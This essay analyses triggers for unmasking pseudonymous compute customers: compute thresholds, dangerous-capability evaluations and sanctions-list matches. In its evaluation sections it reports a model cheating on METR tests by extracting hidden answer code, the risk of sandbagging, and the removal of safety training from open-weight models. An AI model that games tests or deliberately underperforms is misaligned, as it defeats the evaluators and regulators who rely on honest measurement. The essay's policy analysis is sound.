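Seferis and Fist prefer to "err on the side of caution" and inspect a harmless job rather than miss a training run. They expect unnecessary inspections to be a small burden because few companies can afford frontier training. This is reasonable if the matter ends when the inspector finds a harmless job, such as a weather model. If the same alarm revealed the customer's name, accepting false alarms would need a new justification.

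The proposed speed limit on computation would be low enough that a customer staying under it would need three or four years to train a frontier model. For a 10²⁶ FLOP model and a three-year minimum, the limit is about 10¹⁸ operations a second, or roughly 2,600 H100s at 40 percent utilisation. A customer that rented 3,000 H100s for one week would exceed the limit while using less than 1 percent of 10²⁶ FLOP. An inspector could deal with that customer in an afternoon, but revealing its name would be hard to justify.

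When few customers are splitting training runs to stay below the threshold, even a test with a modest error rate can flag mostly innocent customers. Suppose 200 customers are large enough to screen and two of them are splitting a run. A test that catches both and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would identify about twelve customers, ten of whom were not splitting a run.

An unmasking rule could drop the speed limit and use only the sum of compute, but it would then add consecutive jobs together even if they belonged to different models. A company that trained five separate models of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, although none of its models came close. The rule could instead add only the jobs that the customer declares to be connected, but a customer that was splitting up a run to stay below the threshold would not declare them.

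A customer could also stay below the threshold by spreading a run over more time than the counting period covers. With a 12-month period, a run of nearly 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP spread evenly over 18 months would never exceed 10²⁶ in any 12. An 18-month period would prevent this for developers who work as fast as Seferis and Fist expect, but it would also add up more unrelated work by customers who rent chips continuously.

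A better arrangement would keep the inspection but do it before revealing the customer's name. When the sum passes the threshold, an auditor could ask the customer, through its provider and under its pseudonym, to show that the jobs produced separate models. The identity holder would release the name only if the customer could not show this. The auditor would have to determine whether one job started from the results of another, but not whether the customer was dangerous. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that chips able to confirm such facts without exposing the customer's code would take two to four years to introduce.

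### One customer, one pseudonym

Summing a customer's compute works only if the customer keeps one pseudonym across all its runs and providers. Otherwise, a company that rents chips through several subsidiaries could stay below the threshold under each pseudonym. An identity holder could prevent this by giving companies with the same ultimate owner the same pseudonym. It would then need a definition of control and would have to update its records whenever a company changed hands. Providers would also need a central registry or a shared method of deriving pseudonyms from verified identities.

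No registry can include in a customer's total the compute used from providers outside the scheme. Seferis and Fist consider international coordination the main obstacle to their proposal, ahead of any technical problem.

Network traffic offers a partial check. The authors say that a training run should normally exchange no data with the outside world, so regular traffic between two large jobs is suspicious. A provider could also look for such traffic between jobs run under different pseudonyms. But a developer might exchange data regularly with a supplier or research partner, so traffic could justify asking whether two pseudonyms belong to the same customer without proving that they do.

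### Training in parts that barely communicate

Seferis and Fist concede only one case in which the test would fail, a run whose parts exchange almost no data. A developer might, for example, train the specialised sections of a model separately and join them at the end. The test would then count the parallel jobs separately instead of adding them together. They doubt that this would work at the frontier, partly because the models in the experiments they cite, from 2023 and 2024, had at most a billion parameters and were trained on four servers with eight chips each.

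Developers have since gone much further. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast connections. In the newer methods, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) used eight such groups at Google to train models of up to 9 billion parameters. It matched the results of ordinary training while using about a hundredth of the bandwidth. In a related experiment, Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, roughly what existing internet connections between data centers can provide.

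Other groups have pooled chips belonging to different owners. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, the largest such run up to March 2026. Anyone with enough hardware could join. In *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), most contributors were people with consumer graphics cards, and the run was 63 percent as efficient as a conventional H100 cluster. The table compares the compute used in these runs and two earlier ones, calculated as six operations per parameter per token.

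| Model | Source of the chips | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 approved sites | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 0.6% |
| Consilience | Approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 2.9% |
| Covenant-72B | Open participation, at least eight B200 chips each | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 4.8% |
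| Pluralis-8B (*Agora*) | 330 machines, mostly consumer cards | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.3% |

These runs are still small. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest completed ones were about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. It found that they were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but concluded that they were unlikely to catch up this decade. Epoch AI considered frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but doubted that such projects could gather enough chips.

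A customer could stay anonymous, though, by training a model above the threshold without being counted as doing so, even if the model is below the frontier. If the compute used in internet-trained runs kept growing 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's level, it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in spring 2027 and 10²⁶ around the end of that year. Growth may well be slower, and Pluralis-8B, four months later, used far less compute than Covenant-72B. But such runs could pass a fixed threshold uncounted years before they match the largest ones.

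The amount of traffic is falling too. Participants in Covenant-72B sent an update once every 30 steps and compressed it more than 146-fold. Together, these measures cut traffic about 4,400-fold compared with sending full updates after every step. Seferis and Fist argued that a frontier run would still be easy to detect after a 1,000-fold reduction. They may still be right, since updates sent at regular intervals leave a pattern. But a provider would have to set the limit on data exchange lower than they had in mind, and would then flag more ordinary traffic. Researchers are still working to reduce traffic further. *SPICE* (2026), published in November, gets better results on slow networks by having each participant exchange less data with more of the others.

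How much distributed training weakens a trigger depends on who owns the hardware. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates large cloud companies that train across several of their own sites from communities that train over the internet with no central control. The first practice is becoming more common for reasons unrelated to regulation. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* that the largest clusters are outgrowing single sites. If one customer uses all the sites under one pseudonym, a rule that adds up all its compute, whether or not the jobs communicate, will still catch the run. However, it will also catch more customers who are running unrelated jobs in parallel.

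For a community run, it may not be clear whose name to release. Every contributor to Covenant-72B could be far below any threshold, and in *Agora*'s system no participant holds the complete model. If there is an organiser, the regulator could treat them as the customer. Otherwise it needs other tools. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting and limits on the memory and compute of individual clusters.

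### Building on an existing model

A customer can also get a capable model without splitting up a training run, by starting from a model someone else has trained. Anyone can download Llama 3.1, which Meta trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a customer spends another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP improving it, the total is 4 × 10²⁵, but the customer's compute provider has counted only a twentieth of that. Adding up all the customer's jobs wouldn't help, because the rest of the compute was used by Meta.

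Some of the work of improving a model may not look like training either. Epoch AI describes how Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by training an existing 32-billion-parameter model to reason better, using more than 800 machines. The model generated many attempts at each problem, a program scored them, and the training software adjusted the weights to favour the better attempts. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as adjusting the weights. To a provider, generating attempts can look like a finished model answering users, so a count limited to recognisable training might include only a fifth of the total compute.

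Seferis and Fist raise another case, in which a customer removes the safety training from a powerful open-weight model (one that anybody can download). Researchers have shown that this can be easy and cheap. This customer might worry a regulator more than most frontier developers do, yet would stay far below any plausible compute threshold.

### Cash deposits and large shareholdings

US law has used numerical thresholds to trigger identity reporting in finance for more than half a century. Under rules made after the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, a bank must give the Treasury the name of any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day, whatever the money is for. The Supreme Court upheld this requirement in 1974. The bank adds together smaller transactions on the same day if it knows they are by or for the same person.

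People can easily avoid a one-day counting period by spreading a deposit over a week. In 1986, Congress made it a crime to split transactions to prevent a report, even if the money is legal. This offence, called structuring, deters some of the splitting that a longer counting period would catch, but a prosecutor has to prove the person's purpose. A compute rule with an 18-month period would depend less on such an offence.

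Clustering just below $10,000 is hard to observe directly, because banks don't routinely report smaller deposits. They do report suspicious ones, and structuring, which means keeping transactions small to avoid a report, has long been among the most common reasons they give. Banks therefore often suspect avoidance, but their reports don't establish how many of those customers were hiding anything. Terry Dehko, a grocer in Michigan, made frequent deposits below $10,000 because his insurance covered cash only up to that amount. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized more than $35,000 from his store's account in 2013 and later returned it.

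Cases like his were common. In 2017 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, examined 278 structuring investigations and found that the money came from a legal source in 91 percent of them. Two years later Congress restricted such seizures to money from an illegal source or money that someone had structured to conceal another crime.

The rule for shareholders is better at combining related parties. Anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares in a listed US company generally has to disclose their identity publicly. The rule applies to whoever can vote or sell the shares, even if someone else is the registered holder, and it counts investors who act together as one. A compute scheme could use both ideas to decide which companies share a pseudonym. Common ownership is fairly easy to check, but showing that two independent companies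 have agreed to act together takes an investigation.

There is less evidence of clustering just below 5 percent, but investors have tried to stay under it. TCI, a London hedge fund, built up much of its position in the American railway company CSX through swaps, contracts that pay out as the share price moves without transferring any shares. Although the threshold was a precise number, a court had to decide whether TCI had crossed it. In 2008 a federal judge found that TCI had used the swaps to avoid disclosure and treated it as the owner of the underlying shares. The appeals judges later disagreed among themselves about whether swaps should count this way.

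The best measurement comes from a related European rule with two thresholds. Investors who bet on a fall in a company's share price had to report their position privately to the regulator when it reached 0.2 percent of the company's shares, and disclose it publicly when it reached 0.5 percent. *Flying under the Radar* (Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic, 2021) used the private German reports to show that a considerable share of investors avoided crossing the public threshold, and that positions clustered just below it.

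Compute customers would probably behave similarly if they valued their anonymity. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute are too rough to show whether developers already stop just short of official thresholds. A pseudonymous scheme would produce much better data, because the regulator would see the size of every run above the lower threshold. If many runs ended at 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the regulator would know that customers were avoiding the higher threshold, without learning who they were. But it couldn't tell from run sizes alone which customers had trained a slightly smaller model, as the rule allows, and which had hidden part of a larger run.

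### Should suspected structuring reveal the customer?

The argument for making suspected structuring a trigger is that, under a simple threshold, a customer loses nothing by dividing a run to stay below it. If the provider notices, the regulator at worst learns a name it would have learned anyway. A separate trigger based on suspicion would also catch some customers whose hidden compute nobody could fully count.

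But an automatic rule needs an event to trigger it, and suspicion is a matter of opinion. If the trigger is the alarm from Seferis and Fist's test, the rule will expose customers for renting many chips for a week. If the trigger is a provider's belief that a customer meant to avoid the threshold, the rule is no longer automatic, because the provider has to judge each case. If the law punished providers for missing a case, they would also have a reason to report too readily, and customers reported by mistake would lose their anonymity. The history of cash seizures suggests that many people who appear to be structuring transactions have nothing else to hide.

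Most of the benefit is available without this trigger. If a customer splits a run into smaller jobs under one pseudonym, adding up their compute can reveal the split, whatever the customer intended. If the identity holder discovers that two pseudonyms belong to the same owner, it can merge them, recalculate the total, and release the name only if the total is above the threshold. Suspicious traffic or a series of jobs ending just below the threshold could lead to an inspection that leaves the pseudonym in place.

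The rule would still need a penalty for deliberately splitting a run to stay below the threshold, because customers would otherwise have little reason not to try it. Prosecutors could bring a case after the customer's combined compute had triggered the release of their name, and they would have to prove in court that the customer split the run to avoid the rule.

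## Should a finding of dangerous capability reveal the customer?

A trigger based on what a model can do might catch the customer that strips the safety training from an open-weight model, and would spare the meteorological institute with its enormous weather model. It requires a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help somebody cause serious harm, for instance by making a pathogen or breaking into computer networks. Testers give the model tasks and the software tools to attempt them, and often compare its results with those of human experts.

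### Turning a test result into an event

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, produces one of the best-known scores. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and records how often a model succeeds at each one. A curve fitted to the results gives the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

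The exponent *b* describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The score is *h*, the "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. This score matters for safety because a model that could do AI researchers' work might bring about other dangerous abilities sooner.

An unmasking rule could reveal the name of any customer whose model has a time horizon above 24 hours. To apply it, a tester would also need to know how to treat attempts in which the model cheats. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts.

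| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Above 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range | Yes |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. A drafter would have to decide in advance how to treat cheating, which version of the model to test, which tools it may use and how many attempts it gets. The rule would also need to name the version of the test. When METR (2026) revised its collection of tasks in January, models' scores changed mainly because of the new tasks and random noise. If the rule referred only to METR's current test, a customer could lose its anonymity because the test had been updated.

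The drafter must also choose which part of the confidence interval counts. If the whole interval had to lie above 24 hours, neither interval in the table would set off the trigger, even though one has a best estimate of 71 hours. If only the upper end had to reach 24 hours, both would.

### The thresholds that developers use

Several developers set capability thresholds in their safety policies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such policies as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the EU. The thresholds are obvious candidates for a trigger, but most describe a situation, and somebody has to decide whether it has arrived. The table summarises the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July.

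| Threshold | What the model could do | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | How much help is significant |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | What the team could have done without it |
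| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | What is plausible, given how people use the model |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or help double the pace of AI progress | How fast progress would have been otherwise |

Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its first policy, in 2023, relied on tests chosen in advance and automatically required stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. Thirteen months later, the company dropped both features. It had found that fixed tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also no longer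 thought that the ability to copy itself and adapt called for those safeguards, so a model with that ability now reaches a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing.

This history is discouraging for an identity trigger. Anthropic had full access to its own models and still preferred judgement to an automatic rule. Between April and July 2026 it also reworded its threshold for automated research twice and its threshold for new weapons once. It acknowledged that the automated-research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A scheme that adopted Anthropic's thresholds would have changed its trigger three times in four months.

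METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. The time-horizon test had produced no usable figure, so METR relied on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to reach an opinion, but an identity holder could not have reached the same answer by comparing a number with a limit.

Developers can sign the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the four kinds of risk that the Code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. For each risk they identify, developers write their own scenarios of how it could cause harm and then analyse them, partly through model evaluations. This allows for new methods,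 but two developers with equally capable models could choose different tests and reach different findings.

The Code is more useful for deciding who attests. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must have independent outside evaluators test their models unless a model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies with the Code or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

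### Testing a model without naming its developer

For a pseudonymous customer, the test could work as follows.

1. The provider's count of compute reaches the level at which testing becomes due, and the provider notifies the customer.
2. The provider records a hash of the finished model's weights, a short code that would change if anybody altered the file.
3. The customer gives an approved tester access to the model through the provider, under the customer's pseudonym.
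4. The tester runs the named tests and signs a certificate that states the pseudonym, the hash, the test version and whether the result passed the threshold.
5. The tester sends the certificate to the identity holder, who releases the name if the result was above the threshold.

The hash ties the certificate to one particular file. It can't prove that the file is the best model the customer trained, because the provider doesn't see what the training produced.

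The tester may well work out who built the model. Many models output their developer's name when asked, and a customer that trained its model not to do this would be submitting a slightly different model from the one it meant to use. The realistic aim is to keep the name from the regulator and bind the tester to secrecy. Testers already work under such terms. METR, for example, signed a confidentiality agreement before evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol. But the name could then also leak from the tester.

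Anonymity also restricts what the tester can find out. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without the usual safety restrictions, and the model's unedited reasoning. A customer could supply all of this under a pseudonym. But OpenAI also answered questions about its practices and reported incidents from inside the company. An anonymous customer would find it hard to provide that information without revealing its identity, and the tester would find it harder to trust because the customer would have no reputation at stake.

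The contract between tester and developer would have to change too. OpenAI had the legal right to block METR from publishing conclusions that depended on confidential information, although METR says OpenAI's review altered none of its conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A customer with that power over a certificate could keep its identity hidden. The tester should therefore work for the scheme and send its certificate without needing the customer's approval, even if the evidence behind it stays confidential.

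A customer can do little to challenge a finding based on confidential evidence, even though there may be much to challenge. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

### How far a score can move

Testers can miss an ability by not trying hard enough to draw it out. A model may fail a task with one set of instructions and succeed with better tools, more attempts or a little extra training. METR believes that even the rate of cheating it observes depends on the prompts and the wording of the tasks. A rule could set a budget for this effort. Anthropic's early policy set aside 1 percent of compute, but the company replaced the figure with a general requirement to match the effort an adversary would make, after finding that specific methods can go out of date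 as research advances. A fixed budget makes results comparable but lets through a model that becomes dangerous with slightly more work.

A model may also score below its true ability. Its developer could train it to fail certain questions, or the model could recognise a test and hold back, which researchers call sandbagging. For METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the testers used AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 and judged deliberate underperformance unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made them more confident that the scores were not misleading. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning at length about the evaluation itself. METR warned that later models might learn to hide bad behaviour better, and that a tester can't rule this out without deep access to a developer's internal systems. A customer would find it hard to grant that access and stay pseudonymous.

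Even if the model does its best, the measurement is weakest among the hardest tasks. In its January test, METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Estimates are therefore imprecise. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found the growth trend robust but individual scores much less so. If the human times were systematically off by as much as two people typically differ, a score would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model measured at 24 hours might belong anywhere from about 10 to 55 hours.

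Cotra's interval was wide partly because the test was close to saturation, the point at which the best models complete nearly every task and the test can't tell them apart. Saturation is less of a problem for a trigger than for a ranking, because a model that completes every task has clearly passed any threshold well within the range the test can measure. But if the regulator wants to set the threshold above that range, to unmask only the most capable developers, no test can show that a model has reached it.

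Harder tests take a long time to prepare. Having two experts attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 working hours. METR nevertheless added much longer tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that those skills were getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks call for judgement. In one, which is scored by expert opinion, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). If automated research is the danger, a trigger that uses only automatically checkable tasks may fire too early, because it leaves out the part of research at which models are still weak.

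In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam argues more broadly that these scores exaggerate what models can do. Naam compared benchmark-based estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Real work inside a company is messier than a test, so the gap doesn't prove that the tests are wrong about what a model can do under good conditions. But a regulator that unmasks a customer because of a 24-hour score shouldn't assume that the model can replace a researcher for three working days.

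### When a bad result costs a name

A customer that would lose its anonymity after a bad result has a reason not to test. If testing is voluntary, the customer can skip the tests, choose an undemanding tester, or stop as soon as the results begin to look worrying. Besides preventing the trigger from working, this leaves the customer without knowledge of which safeguards its model needs.

The usual remedy is to make testing compulsory above a certain amount of compute and release the name of any customer that refuses. Refusal is a much better trigger than a finding because nobody would have to decide what the model can do. The rule could, for example, require a valid certificate within 60 days of the end of training, and the identity holder would only have to check whether one had arrived.

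Suppose a customer values its anonymity at $10 million and would lose it by refusing a test. Testing costs $1 million, and a bad finding would cost the customer its anonymity and $5 million in delays. If *p* is the chance of a bad finding, testing costs the customer 1 + 15*p* million dollars on average, while refusing costs $10 million. The customer does better to test as long as *p* is below 60 percent. Under a voluntary scheme, it would do better not to test. Customers that are fairly sure of a bad result will still refuse, but the regulator then gets their names without the finding, and would have to use its ordinary powers to investigate.

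The EU already has powers of this kind over developers whose names it knows. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Compulsory testing also requires staff, and the whole evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Commission's AI Office began with formal requests for information, sent on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

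A shortage of testers would make the refusal trigger unfair, because a customer waiting for an appointment hasn't refused testing. The 60 days should stop running once the customer has made its model available. A customer whose training run failed also needs a way to show that it has no model to test. The Code's exemption for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator deals with a similar problem, but an unmasking rule would give customers a motive not to look hard for an evaluator. If the scheme assigned the testers, it wouldn't need the exemption.

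Partial cooperation is harder to handle than refusal. A customer might provide the model but withhold its unedited reasoning, or limit the tester to so few attempts that the result means little. The drafter can reduce the problem by listing exactly what the customer must hand over and having the tester certify receipt of each item. The list can't cover everything, and a customer that delivers all of it may still have trained the model to underperform. Once refusal has consequences, that kind of training would be the easiest remaining way to hide a dangerous model.

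Compulsory testing also loses the main advantage of a capability trigger. If testing is required only above a compute threshold, a customer that uses little compute to strip the safety training from a downloaded model never has to test. Lowering the threshold enough to include that customer would mean testing many ordinary customers, and there aren't enough testers even for the largest ones.

### Harmless customers with capable models

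Tests measure a model's abilities and can't reveal the customer's purpose. A model that a security company trains to find and repair software flaws will score much the same as one trained by a group planning to exploit them. A university laboratory working on vaccines may need a model that knows a lot about dangerous viruses. Anthropic allows for such work in its own products by exempting some trusted users from the filters that block hazardous material. An unmasking rule could include a similar exemption if the identity holder confirmed, without naming the customer, that a pseudonym belonged to an accredited laboratory. Somebody would have to run the accreditation, and a regulator might reasonably want to know about a dangerous model even when a reputable organization has it.

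Other customers would score highly because of the model they started with. If a hospital adapts a capable open-weight model to summarise patient records, its version will also keep the original's programming ability, and the hospital would fail the test for something that anybody can download. The tester could also score the original and count only the improvement. The hospital would then pass, but so would a customer that removed the original's safety training, unless the tester also compared which harmful requests each version refuses.

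At the rate AI models have been improving, a capability threshold that reveals one developer today will soon reveal most customers who have to take the test, because rare abilities soon become common. In January 2026 the longest time horizon that METR had measured, meaning the length of task a model can complete, was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Newsroom America reported that on METR's original chart, the time horizon of the best models doubled every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold in a year.

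A drafter could tie the threshold to the best publicly available model, so that the trigger reveals only customers whose models can do something new. Anthropic's new-weapons threshold instead uses a fixed comparison with what a team could do using the best models of 2023. A fixed threshold continues to identify models that could help make a weapon, however common they become. A threshold that rises as public models improve reveals fewer harmless customers, but once a company has released one dangerous model, others can build its equal anonymously.

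### A finding after the training

The customer has to train a model before anyone can test it, so the finding can't warn a regulator that a dangerous run is about to start. Testing partly trained versions would produce the finding sooner. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) treats evaluation as ongoing throughout a model's life, and Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of later improvements. But developers often bring out a model's abilities in the last stages of training, so a test that finds no dangerous capability halfway through is weak evidence that the finished model will have none.

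By the time a finished model fails the test, its weights already exist and a thief could copy them. The developer may also have been using the model for weeks. Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage by misaligned AI to arise first inside the major AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. A rule could forbid extensive internal use until the tester has sent its certificate, but the provider would struggle to distinguish that use from testing. If the customer had to wait for the certificate before releasing the model, the regulator would at least learn the customer's name in time to discuss safeguards.

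## Should a match with a sanctions or ownership list reveal the customer?

A government may object to a customer because of who the customer is, regardless of what model it trains. The United States bans American companies from dealing with thousands of named people and organisations, and restricts the technology that many others can receive. A list trigger would release a customer's name if the customer or its owner appeared on such a list. The check doesn't require a finished model, so it can happen before training begins.

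If the regulator checks customers' names against the list, it sees every name, so even customers that aren't on the list lose their anonymity. To avoid this, either someone else has to compare the names, or the regulator needs a way to compare them in encrypted form.

### Comparing names the regulator can't see

The simplest approach is for the compute provider to check the list before giving the customer a pseudonym. The provider already has the customer's legal name and owners, and the regulator never sees the names of customers that pass. But after that check, a government could add the customer to the list halfway through a training run, or a company on the list could buy the customer.

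The identity holder could therefore repeat the check whenever the list changes or a customer reports a new owner. For a public list, it only has to download the latest version. The weakness is that the identity holder both finds the match and certifies it. If it is also the provider, it would be reporting a paying customer, and it could avoid this by setting its matching software to catch only the most obvious cases. An auditor could test for this by registering dummy customers under names from the list and counting how many the identity holder reports.

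The third answer is private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the entries two lists have in common without showing either side the rest. The cryptographer Catherine Meadows described an early version in 1986. It works because raising a number to two powers gives the same result in either order, so (3²)⁵ equals (3⁵)². The parties do the arithmetic in a number system where someone who doesn't know the exponent can't feasibly recover the original number from the result.

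1. The identity holder and the regulator write their entries in the same format and use a public function, *H*, to turn each entry into a number.
2. The identity holder chooses a secret exponent *a*. For each customer *x*, it sends the regulator *H*(*x*)ᵃ, which looks like a random number.
3. The regulator chooses its own secret exponent *b* and raises each number it has received to that power. It returns the results, *H*(*x*)ᵃᵇ, in the same order, along with *H*(*y*)ᵇ for each entry *y* on its list.
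4. The identity holder raises the regulator's entries to the power *a*, which gives *H*(*y*)ᵃᵇ.
5. The identity holder compares the two sets of numbers. If two are equal, the customer and the list entry are the same, and it releases that customer's name.

The regulator learns how many customers there are, and the identity holder learns how long the list is. Without the exponents, the regulator could apply *H* to every company name it could think of and compare the results.

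This method adds little when the list is public, because the identity holder can check the names itself. It is useful if the government wants to keep its list secret, for example because some of the companies on it are under investigation. But a secret list would let officials test guesses. An official who suspected that a pseudonym belonged to Mistral could add Mistral to the list and wait for a match. With a public list, the official would have to accuse the company openly. A judge could approve each secret entry, but then somebody would be judging individual cases again. An automatic trigger should probably use only public lists, with the identity holder repeating the check.

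### What the lists contain

The US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) names people and organisations whose property Americans must freeze. Unmasking customers who match this list would add little, at least for American providers. A provider that finds an SDN among its customers must already freeze any property it holds for the customer, such as prepaid fees, and report this to the Treasury within 10 business days.

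The Entity List has a narrower effect. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports. Anyone sending certain American goods, software or technology to a company on the list needs a licence. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules didn't cover providing computing power through the cloud. For years, then, a company that couldn't buy a chip could often rent one legally. A match with the Entity List would therefore give a regulator information it might not get from anyone else.

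Other rules apply to any company that is headquartered in a certain country or has an ultimate parent headquartered there. These rules don't name companies, so the identity holder has no list to check and must find out who owns the customer and where that owner is headquartered.

An international scheme would also need agreement on whose lists to use. The UN Security Council's sanctions list binds every member state but names few technology companies. The American lists name many, including large Chinese ones, and China is unlikely to accept those lists as a neutral test.

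### How the wrong company comes to match

Even a simple list is hard to check by name. Beihang University in Beijing, which is on the Entity List, also calls itself the Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, so a program that compares spellings could take it for two universities. The program could also take unrelated companies for the same one, because different Chinese characters often have the same spelling in the Latin alphabet. Several companies can all be "Huaxin" in English.

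Screening software therefore looks for similar names as well as identical ones. A common method counts how many letters must be added, removed or changed to turn one name into the other. "Huaxin" and "Huaxing" differ by one letter, so they could be two companies or one company's name mistyped. If the software accepts larger differences, it finds more disguised names but also flags more innocent customers.

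Banks and their software suppliers commonly estimate that more than 90 percent of sanctions alerts are false, although few publish the underlying data. TransUnion, an American credit bureau, once checked consumers against the Treasury's sanctions list using only their first and last names. During seven months of 2011, it had misleading alerts on the files of 8,185 people, according to the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*. The case began when a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because of such an alert.

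A compute scheme would have far fewer customers than a credit bureau, but false matches would still accumulate over repeated checks. If a registry holds 300 customers and the list gains 1,000 names in a year, the software has to compare 300,000 pairs. If it wrongly matches one pair in 20,000, it will produce 15 false matches, possibly in a year when none of the customers were actually added to the list.

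Better software reduces the number of false matches. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (2025), Jeffrey Allen and Max Hatfield of the Federal Reserve Board compared large language models with conventional name-matching methods. On average, the language models produced 92 percent fewer false matches than the best conventional method and found 11 percent more of the true ones. They were also more than 10,000 times slower, but that would hardly matter for a few hundred customers. An identity holder could reasonably use such a model to decide which matches a person should review first. Releasing a name based on the model's output alone would be harder to defend, because any remaining false match could expose a company that isn't on the list.

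### Letting only exact matches release a name

A drafter could avoid most false matches by treating matches on identification numbers differently from matches on names. Every company registered in China has an 18-character code, and many companies have a 20-character Legal Entity Identifier, which banks use to tell them apart. Both include check characters that expose most typing errors. The identity holder could release the customer's name automatically if the customer's number is identical to one on the list, but a person would have to examine the match first if only the names are similar.

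A rule that requires an exact match on registration number correctly reveals a listed company that opens an account under its own number, even if it uses an unfamiliar English name. The rule also correctly keeps a harmless company anonymous when its name is one letter away from a listed name, because its number is different. But it misses a new subsidiary of a listed company, because the subsidiary has its own number. It also misses a listed company whose entry contains no number.

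The fourth case would be common. Some SDN entries include registration numbers, but Entity List entries usually consist of names, aliases and addresses. An automatic trigger that required an exact registration number match would rarely expose the wrong company, but it would also rarely identify companies on today's Entity List. BIS could partly fix this by adding the registration numbers it knows to its entries.

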